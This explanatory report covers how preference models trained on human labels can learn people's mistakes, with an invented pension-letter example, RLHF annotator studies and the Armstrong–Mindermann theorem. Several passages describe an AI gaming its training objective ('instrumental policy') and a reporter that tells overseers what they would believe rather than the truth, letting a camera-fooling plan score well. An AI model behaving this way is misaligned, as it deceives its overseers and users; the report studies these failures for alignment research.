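# Learning what a person would want on reflection from labels that contain their mistakes

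## Two models that fit the same labels

Many machine-learning systems learn what to do from human judgements. Developers show people many cases, such as pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer each person prefers, and fit a model to those preferences. Chatbot makers rely on a version of this called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to write the kind of answer that people rated highly. But people make mistakes, and they would take back some of their judgements if they had more time or heard a better argument. A model fitted to their judgements may learn to predict what they would want on reflection, or what they would actually say, mistakes included. These two kinds of model give nearly the same answers on cases that people have already judged, but their answers can differ widely on new cases.

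This matters most in the setting that Irving and Askell (2019) describe in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, where developers ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of their values on the answers, and then optimise an AI system to do well according to that model. The paper defines values as whatever leads people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". But the people answering have limited knowledge and a range of biases, so the model has to learn their corrected choices from data that consist of uncorrected ones.

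### How a model learns from labels

A *label* is a judgement a person actually gave about a case, such as which of two answers is better. A *model* is a formula with many adjustable numbers (billions in a large neural network) that takes in a case and returns a judgement. *Training* changes those numbers step by step so the model's judgements match the labels more closely.

The *labelled set*, D, contains the cases that have labels. The *target set*, D*, contains the cases on which the model's answers will matter. *Generalisation* is what a model trained on D does with cases in D* whose labels it never received. If D and D* are random draws from the same pool, a model that does well on D will usually do about as well on D*, given enough labels. If the cases in D* differ in kind from those in D, good results on D guarantee much less, because models that agree on almost all of D may disagree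 throughout D*.

The sequence 2, 4, 8 continues with 16 if the rule is doubling, and with 14 if the rule is to add 2, then 4, then 6. Both rules fit the three given numbers equally well, so a learner that picks 16 must do so for some other reason. A learner's *prior* is whatever makes it favour one hypothesis over another before it sees the data, or when the data fit both. Neural networks have priors too, although these are not written down explicitly. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, an explanatory post, attributes a network's prior to the features of its architecture and training process that make it more likely to fit some functions than others.

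Labels can contain random or systematic errors. A *random error* is a mistake that no feature of the case predicts, such as pressing the wrong button by accident. These errors average out over many labels. A *systematic error* follows a pattern, so it recurs when the same person provides more labels, and a model can learn to predict it. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong gives procrastination as one of several human irrationalities that do not easily fit the formula "true preferences + noise".

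There is good evidence that the kind of labels developers collect contain patterned errors. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers in different tones, some authoritative and persuasive, others cautious and uncertain. Paid annotators who could not see the instructions about tone marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The annotators missed factual errors in general, and they missed more of them in the assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers' own check found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be false. Scores for overall quality rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues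 caution that they cannot tell which causes which, since good answers may simply come across as more assertive.

Tone may not be the only such influence. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that which of two behaviours people prefer from an AI agent depends partly on what they believe the agent can do. If so, a false belief about the agent would bias many labels in the same direction.

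### The reflective and the imitative model

A person's *reflective judgement* is the judgement they would give after enough time, information and argument. A *reflective model* matches the person's reflective judgements, while an *imitative model* matches what the person would actually say, mistakes included. Both do so on new kinds of case as well as familiar ones.

The imitative model can be as well engineered as the other, and it may predict the person perfectly. A shop that wants to know which of two packages customers will pick off the shelf should use an imitative model, because it needs to forecast their snap judgements. The mistake is to treat the model's output as a statement of what would be better.

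*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (Christiano, 2021) draws a similar distinction under other names. It imagines an AI that learns to do a task, such as making money for its owner, and also to answer questions about what is going on in the world. It is trained on questions that humans can answer reliably. The *intended policy* answers every question honestly and as well as the AI can. The worry is that the AI may just naturally learn to predict how a human would answer, which works well on the training questions and badly on questions that no human could have answered alone. Training on an objective other than matching human answers does not remove the worry, because the AI might learn to game that objective too. Christiano calls gaming the objective, whatever it is, the *instrumental policy*.

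The other well-known pair comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and another part, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera so that the picture looks normal. A reporter called a *direct translator* puts the predictor's own information into human terms and answers that the diamond is gone. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and answers that the diamond is safe. The training labels come from people judging simpler scenes in which they can follow everything that happens. As long as they label those scenes correctly, the two reporters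 give identical answers on all of them.

Both of these pairs concern answers to factual questions, whereas the problem here concerns preferences. Whether the diamond is in the vault doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and somebody could in principle go and look. The standard for a preference is the person's own reflective judgement, which may be hard to obtain and is perhaps not always settled. The source of the mistake can differ too. The person watching the vault goes wrong because the camera leaves something out, but a person comparing two texts may have everything relevant on the page and still be swayed by the tone. Christiano and colleagues also mostly assume that the labels are free of mistakes and treat data errors in an appendix, while this report is about labels that contain mistakes.

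The two kinds of question overlap, though. As Irving and Askell note, judging one thing better than another usually mixes facts with values. Someone who prefers one letter of financial advice to another is partly judging whether its figures are right. Much of the reasoning about factual questions therefore applies to preferences too, but each piece needs checking first.

### Ten thousand pairs of pension letters

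In an invented example, a firm wants a system that writes letters of advice to people deciding what to do with their pension savings. To train it, the firm asks one person to compare 10,000 pairs of letters. Both letters in a pair answer the same enquiry, and the person marks the one they think is better.

In 8,500 of the pairs, neither letter sounds more confident. In the other 1,500, one does. For example, it might tell the client flatly to move the savings into a new fund, while the other letter explains that the answer depends on tax and on the client's health. The more confident letter is better by the person's own reflective standard in 750 of these pairs and worse in the other 750, so confidence doesn't predict quality. In 300 of the 750 pairs where the more confident letter is worse, the person picks it anyway, always where the gap in quality is small. To keep the arithmetic simple,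 suppose that all the other labels agree with the person's reflective judgements, so there are no random errors.

| Labelled pairs | Number | Label | Reflective judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither letter sounds surer | 8,500 | Better letter | Better letter |
| Surer letter is better | 750 | Surer letter | Surer letter |
| Surer letter is worse, and the person notices | 450 | Other letter | Other letter |
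| Surer letter is worse, and the person picks it | 300 | Surer letter | Other letter |

The reflective model reproduces the last column and the imitative model reproduces the labels. The two models disagree on 300 of the 10,000 labelled pairs, or 3%.

A simple rule could produce such labels. Let *q* be the quality of a letter by the person's reflective standard, and suppose the person adds a small bonus *b* to whichever letter sounds surer before comparing the two. The reflective model ranks letters by *q* alone, while the imitative model ranks them by *q* plus the bonus. The bonus doesn't change the ranking when the surer letter is already better, and it is too small to change the ranking when that letter is much worse. The two models can therefore disagree only when the surer letter is worse by less than *b*, so they agree on most pairs.

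The target set contains the letters the firm will want judged. Suppose that the writers of these letters tried to sound sure, and that the two models disagree on 40% of the pairs. The imitative model matched the person's reflective judgements on 97% of the labelled pairs, but it matches them on 60% of the target pairs, where tossing a coin would match them on 50%.

An increase in confident letters explains only part of the rise in disagreement from 3% to 40%. In the labelled set, half of the surer letters were worse, and the person wrongly preferred 40% of those. If one letter sounded surer in every target pair and those two proportions stayed the same, the models would disagree on 20% of the pairs. To reach 40%, the surer letter must also be the worse one more often, or the gaps in quality must be narrower. Both are plausible when a writer works on tone instead of substance. For example,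 the disagreement reaches 40% if the surer letter is worse in four pairs out of five and the gap is small enough to mislead the person in half of those. These changes in the letters raise the disagreement even though the person's weakness for a confident tone stays the same.

### When a system acts on the learned judgements

If the firm used its model only to sort old letters like the labelled ones, either version would probably do, since a 3% difference is small. In the scheme that Irving and Askell describe, however, the learned judgements steer what the system does. Suppose the firm's system drafts twenty replies to each enquiry and sends the one that the learned model ranks highest. The reflective model gives no credit for a confident tone, but the imitative model favours the more confident draft whenever two are nearly tied, which will often happen among twenty drafts. If the firm also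 trains the drafting system to score well with the imitative model, the training rewards confident drafts, so the learned model itself helps to make the target set differ from the labelled set.

There is only thin evidence of a drift like this in real systems. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, a chat model trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive at the same rated quality than the other models they tested. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models differed in more than their use of human feedback.

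The person went wrong only on near-ties, so a client who receives the second-best of two similar letters loses little, as long as the letters sound about as sure as the surest ones in the labelled set. But the bonus may grow with the tone, and for a letter that sounds surer than any the person has compared, it could outweigh a much larger gap in quality. A system that searches for high-scoring letters would tend to find such letters. The 300 mistaken labels can't show how large a gap the bonus would outweigh, because they come from letters with an ordinary range of tone.

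The stakes also depend on which tasks people give to AI systems. Irving and Askell expect advanced systems to take on more consequential work, such as hiring, medicine and public policy, and to give plausible answers whose errors are hard to see. They add that the systems need not intend to deceive anyone, since a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people call best. The same problem is starker in the diamond example, where the system searches for plans whose results look good. If the reporter is a human simulator, a plan that fools the camera can score as well as one that stops the thief.

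The firm might not notice. If it asked the same person to review the system's choices, that person would approve them as quickly as before and for the same reasons, because an imitative model ranks the letter this person would pick first.

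## What a judgement on reflection is and how far it can be collected

The pension example assumed that each of the 10,000 pairs of letters has a reflective judgement, which the firm hadn't recorded. To record it, the firm would have to decide how much time, information and argument is enough, and then get somebody to compare the two letters with that much of each. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the question of how much is enough has a good answer. Researchers who tried to collect such judgements in 2018 found it harder than they had expected.

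### The advice of a fully informed self

Better information often improves a desire. In Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), a thirsty person stops wanting to drink from a glass when they learn that it holds poison. Information can also create a desire. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) describes someone who would love pineapple if they tried it.

*Full-information accounts* use such cases to define what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) quotes Peter Railton's version, which imagines the person looking at their present situation with full and vivid information about it and about themselves, and making no errors of reasoning. Their good is whatever this informed self would want their actual self to want or pursue. The informed self therefore gives advice, and doesn't just report its own tastes.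 Somebody who knew everything about pensions would be bored by a letter explaining compound interest, but might well choose that letter for their less informed self. The person labelling the letters is judging what is better for a client rather than for themselves, but we can similarly ask what the labeller would say if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned well.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extends the idea into a proposal for what a very powerful AI should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision, and says that his *volition* is for box B. The full proposal concerns what humanity as a whole would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

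The last of those conditions corrects motives as well as beliefs. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is doing it to protect other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. The labeller's liking for a confident tone may be a milder case. If the firm showed the labeller the 300 pairs in which tone decided their choice, they would probably disown those labels. But they might say that anxious clients need a firm recommendation, and then it is less clear that they made a mistake.

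Yudkowsky uses *distance* to mean how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to their present self. At a short distance, they would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At a medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and at a long distance they would be unable to understand it. Most mistakes about pension letters probably involve a short distance, so they are a fairly easy case.

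### Whether one mind could know enough

Sobel argued earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), that the whole approach is unworkable. The difficulty is greatest when the options are entire lives. To compare two lives fairly, the informed self must know what each is like for the person living it, and a description may not convey that. If it lives through them one after the other and remembers everything, the first life changes it, so it can't experience the second as someone who had known nothing else would. If it forgets each life before starting the next, its verdicts at different stages may conflict, and something has to determine which counts.

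Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from choices like the one between a religious and a secular life, and calls the informed self an "Ideal Advisor". Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, illustrates Rosati's objections with a person who freely points out their friends' faults. The advisor needs empathy to appreciate how this hurts the friends. But if the actual person has none, they may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for them, and Rosati holds that a person's good must connect with what they care about. She also doubts that such an advisor is possible, because one who fully appreciated both a life of sympathy and a life of stubborn insensitivity would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference.

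Neither objection is decisive. Norlin points out that Rosati never shows that the advisor is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to difficulties. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers a related charge, that the account identifies people with their current motives and so can't address what kind of person to be. He counts personal ideals among a person's motives. On that view, a tactless person who would like to be kinder has a reason to listen to the empathetic advisor, though one with no such ideal still has none.

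The result may also depend on the order in which the person learns things. Suppose a score represents their view of two letters, positive if they favour the letter recommending a new fund and negative if they favour the other. The score starts at 0. Reading the case for the fund moves it halfway from its current value to +10, and reading the case against moves it halfway to −10. If they read the case for the fund first, the score goes to +5 and then to −2.5, and they reject the fund. In the other order it goes to −5 and then to +2.5, and they accept it. If they keep rereading the two arguments in turn, the score ends up alternating between about +3.3 and −3.3, so the result still depends on which argument they read last.

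A reasoner who weighed the same arguments as evidence, by the rules of probability, would reach the same conclusion either way, so an idealised self might avoid this problem. It is harder to avoid when learning changes what the person cares about, since someone who has come to value security may then judge the case for the fund differently. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible future Freds, each much better educated, would probably design different AIs. He calls such unpredictability *spread*, and proposes that where spread and self-contradiction are too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer instead of guessing.

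### The objection to an inner rational agent

Economists face a version of the same problem. Their standard theory assumes that people have stable preferences that don't depend on context, but experiments keep finding that people lack such preferences. A common response is to treat these departures from the theory as mistakes and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach implicitly assumes, with no psychological basis, that each person contains a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants.

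The objection applies to the pension example, where the quality *q* belongs to the inner agent and the bonus *b* for confidence belongs to the shell. Nobody has observed *q*, and the same labels could come from a person for whom a confident tone is part of what makes a letter good. Choices alone can't rule this out.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that purification needs no inner agent if it relies on *structural* rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of *procedural* rationality (how they reason). The labeller's attitudes sometimes clash. Suppose the bonus for sounding surer is 10 points, and letters A, B and C have qualities 0, 6 and 12, with A sounding surest and C least sure. The labeller prefers A to B (10 against 6), B to C (16 against 12), and C to A (12 against 10). These preferences form a cycle, so at least one has to change,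 and anyone can see this without knowing *q*.

The circle doesn't show which preference to change. Reversing any one of the three gives a consistent ranking, but none of those rankings is C, B, A, the ranking by quality alone. To reach that ranking, the labeller would have to reverse two of the three labels. Checking for consistency can therefore reveal that something has gone wrong without identifying the reflective judgement.

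The person's own view of their preferences can supply some of what is missing. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes that an influence on someone's choices counts as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it one. If the labeller looks at the circle and says that tone shouldn't have mattered, they have identified the mistake. Armstrong also shows why no simple consistency rule can replace the person's judgement. One such rule is that adding a third dessert shouldn't make someone switch between the first two. Most people would agree with it, but a guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake to avoid seeming greedy breaks it for a good reason.

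### Choosing a procedure instead of an ideal

A more modest reply is to drop the requirement that the person be fully informed. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments count only against *full* information, and that Rosati might accept an account based on all that the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself mentions ordinary good conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

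The firm could write such conditions down. For example, it could give the labeller a day to think, the current tax rules, the documents for each product, and a critic's written objections to both letters, then ask them to choose again and treat the second choice as the target. This target doesn't require anyone to live two lives or contain an inner agent. The order of the objections might affect the choice, so the firm can show them in one order to some labellers and in the reverse order to others, and mark a pair of letters as unsettled if the order tends to change the answer.

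The firm has to justify choosing this procedure over others. A week of thought or a different critic might lead to other choices, and asking what an idealised labeller would recommend raises the same question of how to idealise the labeller. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith worries about this circularity, and also about indeterminacy and a kind of passivity, in which people treat their values as something to discover when they partly have to create them. He ends up with a weaker view, in which people can choose how much authority to give the results of various processes.

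Another option is to let the labeller choose the procedure. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), a post about AI systems that infer goals from behaviour, Paul Christiano describes a view that he finds very reasonable and tentatively attributes to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. On this view, people have preferences about how to deliberate, so an AI should learn which way of deliberating they endorse and then use it. This approach helps most with people who have a settled idea of how to think a question through.

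For training a model, the modest reply is the most useful because only it produces data. But it would be wrong to treat the result as final. If a labeller would take back the second choice after another week, a day wasn't enough. Yudkowsky suggests a sensible limit on reconsideration for people who help each other, which is that once a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands.

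### Predicting slow judgements from quick ones

Even a modest procedure takes a lot of time. A careful judgement could take five hours of thought and research, according to Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project web page on this problem. At that rate, reflective labels for all 10,000 pairs would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work.

The project tried to reduce the need for slow judgements by collecting many quick ones and a few slow ones, and training models to predict the slow ones from both. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes two tasks. In one, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. They gave a quick answer within 15 seconds, had another 60 seconds to revise it, and then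 another 180. In the other, they judged whether a political statement was true and could use a search engine, with periods of 30, 90 and 360 seconds. All answers were probabilities.

The researchers collected 18,577 judgements from 619 people on the estimation task and 7,974 from 594 people on the political one. They then hid some of the slow judgements, trained several models on the rest, and measured the average squared difference between each model's predictions and what people had said. A prediction of 0.7 for someone who said 0.9 has an error of 0.04. In the harshest test, the training data included slow judgements for only 3% of its person-question pairs.

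| Prediction of the slow judgement | Estimation, all slow labels | Estimation, 3% of slow labels | Political, all slow labels | Political, 3% of slow labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Matrix method from film recommendation (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
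| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

Compared with always answering 50%, the best model cut the error by 29% on the estimation task but by only 10% on the political one. Much of the gain on the estimation task remained when the models had few slow labels, which is mildly encouraging for a firm that can afford only a few. But the regression used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person. It pooled people's answers to the same question, so it could not make useful predictions for a question that nobody had answered. The firm needs predictions for such cases, because nobody has judged the letters in the target set.

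Predicting a slow judgement is a different task from knowing the truth, as the last row of the table shows. A model that always gave the true answer with full confidence did much worse than one that always predicted 50%, because people remained unsure or wrong even after several minutes. For the political statements, "true" meant the verdict of professional fact-checkers, which Evans and colleagues describe as just an especially slow judgement by an expert.

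They also conclude that their data tested the idea poorly. People's slow answers were more accurate than their quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped, so the models could learn little about the effect of thinking longer. Differences between people were hard to tell from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants on the estimation task may not have differed in skill. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the models also couldn't learn much from the questions' wording. That is probably less of a problem now, since today's language models encode far more knowledge about the world than those available in 2018, but better models don't make up for the fact that people barely change their minds in four minutes.

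Recruitment was difficult too. The researchers tried paid online workers in a pilot, but couldn't find a way to pay them that rewarded honest effort without encouraging them to look up the answers, so they turned to volunteers. They also began a third task, in which volunteers judged how useful machine-learning papers were for their own research. It was the only task about preferences, and too few people took part for the results to be usable.

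### Helping the person to judge

Another way to get better labels is to help the labeller think, so that their judgement after an hour is closer to the one they would reach after a week's reflection. The simplest form of help is a written critique, in which a colleague or a language model lists the faults of each letter for the labeller to read before choosing. If one listed fault is that the more confident letter ignores the client's tax position, the labeller can weigh this against its confident tone.

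A critic can also persuade people to reverse correct judgements, which far outnumber the mistaken ones. Suppose critiques lead the labeller to correct two-thirds of the 300 mistaken labels, but also to reverse 3% of the 9,700 correct ones. The critiques remove 200 mistakes and add 291, so the labels get slightly worse. In the target set, where 40% of the labeller's choices would be mistaken, the same critic would reduce the mistakes to about 15%. A firm that tested the critic only on ordinary letters might therefore discard it, even though it would help a great deal on the target set. The new mistakes may also follow a pattern. If the critic tends to criticise letters that contain few figures, a model trained on the revised labels can learn to favour figures instead of confidence.

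In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who has the better case. Irving and Askell had this method in mind when they called for social scientists, and they proposed testing it with people as the debaters. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. A debater for the cautious letter could point to the one sentence in the other letter that gets the tax rule wrong, and the labeller would need to check only that sentence. But the debaters are competing to persuade a labeller who is easily swayed by confident talk. The effect may cancel out if both argue confidently, but if one is better at sounding sure, the labeller is again swayed by confidence.

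The third kind of help is to break the question into parts. One person checks the figures, another the tax rule, and another whether the advice suits the client's health, and then someone combines their answers. Ought linked its work on slow judgements to a plan of this type, in which quick models learn to predict the judgements of people who have more and more help. One advantage of splitting the question is that someone who checks a single figure never sees the tone of the letter. But small errors add up. If a verdict depends on five parts, and people get each one right 95% of the time independently of the others, all five are right only 77% of the time. Some faults also appear only in the whole, as when every sentence of a letter is accurate but the advice is wrong for this client. Deciding how much each part should count is also a preference judgement, and may itself contain mistakes.

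All three methods change how the firm asks for a judgement, and there is recent evidence that this alone can change the labels. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) had people compare short stretches of driving in a simple game where each move lost a point, each coin gained one, and reaching the goal gained 50. A person can prefer the stretch that has collected more points so far or the one in which the driver made better decisions, and these are sometimes different stretches. When the researchers displayed the numbers relevant to one of these standards, or trained people to apply it, the labels came close to that standard. Rewording the question also had an effect, but it was significant only for some standards in some settings. The training did not carry over reliably to a new domain, where people's labels failed to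 match one of the standards, perhaps because the task was too tiring.

This could help the pension firm, which could ask which letter would leave the client better off, instead of which letter is better, and train the labeller to set tone aside. But the method would work just as well for a standard that the labeller would reject on reflection. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite other researchers' finding that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will shape an AI system. A change in someone's labels after training or assistance is therefore weak evidence that they have moved closer to their reflective judgement. The evidence would be stronger if the person was told what had changed and why, and still stood by the new labels some time later.

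### Questions that have no reflective label yet

The procedures above work best when the person would recognise a mistake once someone pointed it out, as with a wrong tax rule. They offer much less where people don't know what a good answer would look like. In the comments on the same 2016 post, Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, predicts that moral philosophy will be among the last activities to benefit much from AI, because people don't understand what they are doing when they try to work out their values, or how to recognise a correct solution. He adds that most people may wrongly think they know their values. Christiano replies that mistakes in philosophy will probably do only modest harm for some time, and that people can work on them separately from the problem of controlling AI. Even if he is right, nobody can yet collect reflective labels on questions such as how to weigh the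 interests of people who don't yet exist.

Other questions are too far beyond what the person understands now. Yudkowsky's Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and he would need years of teaching before he could say how to build one. By then he might have rejected much of what he now believes, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in the person he had become. Yudkowsky would let such distant selves veto an action more easily than demand one. That may be reasonable for a powerful AI, but a firm can't use it to decide which of two letters to mark as better.

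Pension advice raises a third kind of question, because the choice affects the client decades later, when their preferences may have changed. Armstrong's list of awkward cases includes young people who don't want to have the preferences they should expect to have in old age. A client might decide at 40, after a month's careful thought, to take more risk and retire early, and decide just as carefully at 80 that this was a mistake. The firm could ask older people how they now see such choices and show their answers to the labeller, but that wouldn't settle how much the client at 40 should defer to the judgement they would make at 80.

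## Why choices alone do not separate preferences from mistakes

Quick labels are much cheaper than reflective ones, so the pension firm might hope to collect more quick labels instead. With enough choices from the same person, perhaps it could tell their real preferences from their mistakes.

### The easy goal inference problem

Christiano tests this hope by assuming unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, which is much more than any firm could have. The task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it leaves out every difficulty of gathering data and computing with it, and he still considers it wide open.

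With the table, the firm could perfectly predict which of any two letters the labeller would pick. But the firm wants to send better letters than the labeller would pick, and the table doesn't help with that. In the 300 pairs where tone misled the labeller, it lists the letter that sounds more confident. Developers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but Christiano points out that even a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets a system mimic that person. To do better, the system needs a model of which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, so that it can discard them. He calls this error model "the main affair". More accurate prediction can't supply it, because two different error models can imply the same behaviour.

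Christiano discusses simple error models, which typically assume that people choose at random but lean towards better options. He accepts that this works for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company. He expects a full model of human imperfections to be about as hard to write down as a full model of human behaviour. Asking what the brain is optimising wouldn't help either, because the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what the labeller wants from a pension letter.

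Mistakes make preferences hard to infer when nobody knows what form the mistakes take. A mistake of known form can make a choice more informative. Suppose the firm knew that the labeller adds exactly 10 points to the more confident letter. If the labeller still picked the less confident one, the firm would learn that it was better by more than 10 points, whereas the same choice by an unbiased labeller would show only that it was better. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar effect in simulations. A short-sighted agent took the smaller of two rewards whenever that reward was worth anything, and so revealed whether it was. A rational agent always took the detour to the larger reward, so its choice did not show whether the smaller one had any value.

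### Splitting behaviour into wants and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalize this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person with three mathematical objects. A *policy*, π, lists what the person does in every situation. A *reward function*, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, good and bad. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π, meaning that a person with those wants and that way of reasoning would behave exactly as this one does. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner knows π in full.

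The labeller's situation is a pair of letters, and the action is picking one. In the reasonable account, the reward is the quality *q*, and the planner adds the bonus *b* to the surer letter before picking the letter with the higher total. Three other accounts, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate*, produce the same choices.

One explanation of the labeller's choices has a fully rational planner, which picks the letter with the higher reward. The letter that the labeller would pick gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. Another explanation reverses both the rewards and the planner's rule. The letter that the labeller would pick gets −1, the other gets 0, and the planner picks the letter with the *lower* reward. In the last explanation, every letter gets 0, and the planner is a table of the labeller's choices, which it follows whatever the rewards are.

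| Account of the labeller | Mistakes among the 10,000 labels | Which of two letters the firm should send |
|---|---|---|
| Wants quality, but overrates a confident tone | 300 | The one with higher *q* |
| Wants whatever they pick | 0 | The one they would pick |
| Wants whatever they reject | 10,000 | The one they would reject |
| Wants nothing | 0 | Either |

All four accounts reproduce every label, and would still do so however many labels were added. The second account in effect treats the imitative model as a description of what the labeller wants.

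Any policy is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy. A person's wants are therefore not *identifiable* from their behaviour, meaning that even unlimited data about their behaviour would not determine what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

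Researchers who infer rewards from behaviour already knew of milder ambiguities. For example, doubling every reward changes no rational choice, but this is harmless because the ranking stays the same. Researchers can resolve other ambiguities by watching a rational agent in enough different environments. Watching the labeller in more environments doesn't separate their preferences from their mistakes, because the indifferent planner can copy whatever they do there too.

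The ambiguity can lead to very high *regret*, which is how much worse a system does than the best possible, measured by the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who proved that whatever the system does, its regret on some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose one letter is worth 1 and the other −1, and the firm has no idea which is which. If it picks one, its regret may be 2. If it tosses a coin, its regret is 1 on average, and it can't guarantee a lower average.

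### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the degenerate accounts, even though they look contrived. Scientists often use this preference, known as Occam's razor, to choose between theories that fit the same data.

They measure the simplicity of an object by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity, because any program that prints them has to contain nearly the whole list.

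Take any compatible planner and reward function. A program that outputs them needs only one more short instruction to output the policy, which is to apply the planner to the reward. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate account, for example "reward whatever the policy does, and pick the highest reward". So for every compatible pair (p, R), with K for complexity,

K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

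where c is the length of the extra instructions. If the simplest compatible pair took a million bits and c were 500, each degenerate pair would take at most 1,000,500. The labeller's policy may be very complicated, but the degenerate accounts are hardly more complicated than the simplest account of it.

Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also barely changes the length of the description. A labeller who wants good letters and overrates confidence behaves exactly like one who wants bad letters and reasons backwards, but a firm that settled on the reversed description would send the worst of its twenty drafts.

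The argument so far shows only that some very bad accounts are nearly as simple as the simplest one. To conclude that simplicity would favour them, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable account to be considerably more complex. They call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. A reasonable account, in their sense, fits human judgements about rationality, and it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so a reasonable account seems to contain information about whoever is judging as well as the person judged. Philosophers and economists have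 looked for a simple rule that extracts preferences from behaviour, but every candidate remains disputed.

This is the weakest step, because the shortest description of the policy may be very complex too, not just the reasonable account. If the shortest program for the labeller's behaviour works out the quality of each letter and then adds a bonus for tone, the reasonable account is barely more complex than that program. One referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that published the paper, objected that the submitted version simply assumed that facts about bias stay complex even for someone who knows the whole policy. The referee later found the explanation in the reply convincing, but had also asked for an upper limit on the constants.

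The size of the constants matters because a simplicity prior usually halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit. If the reasonable account were the simplest and reversing its signs took ten more bits, the prior would give it 1,024 times the weight of the reversed account. But a ten-bit gap means little, because complexity depends on the programming language, and the difference between two languages can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which their instructions are short. They admit that someone could contrive a language in which the right account has the shortest description.

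Other measures of simplicity seem to run into similar trouble. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help much. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because each degenerate account has one trivial half. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate accounts, but it would probably still allow mixtures of them. In his note introducing Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, however, Rohin Shah says that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the methods that discourage complexity in machine learning, though he finds it suggestive. How strongly trained neural networks prefer simple functions is a separate empirical question.

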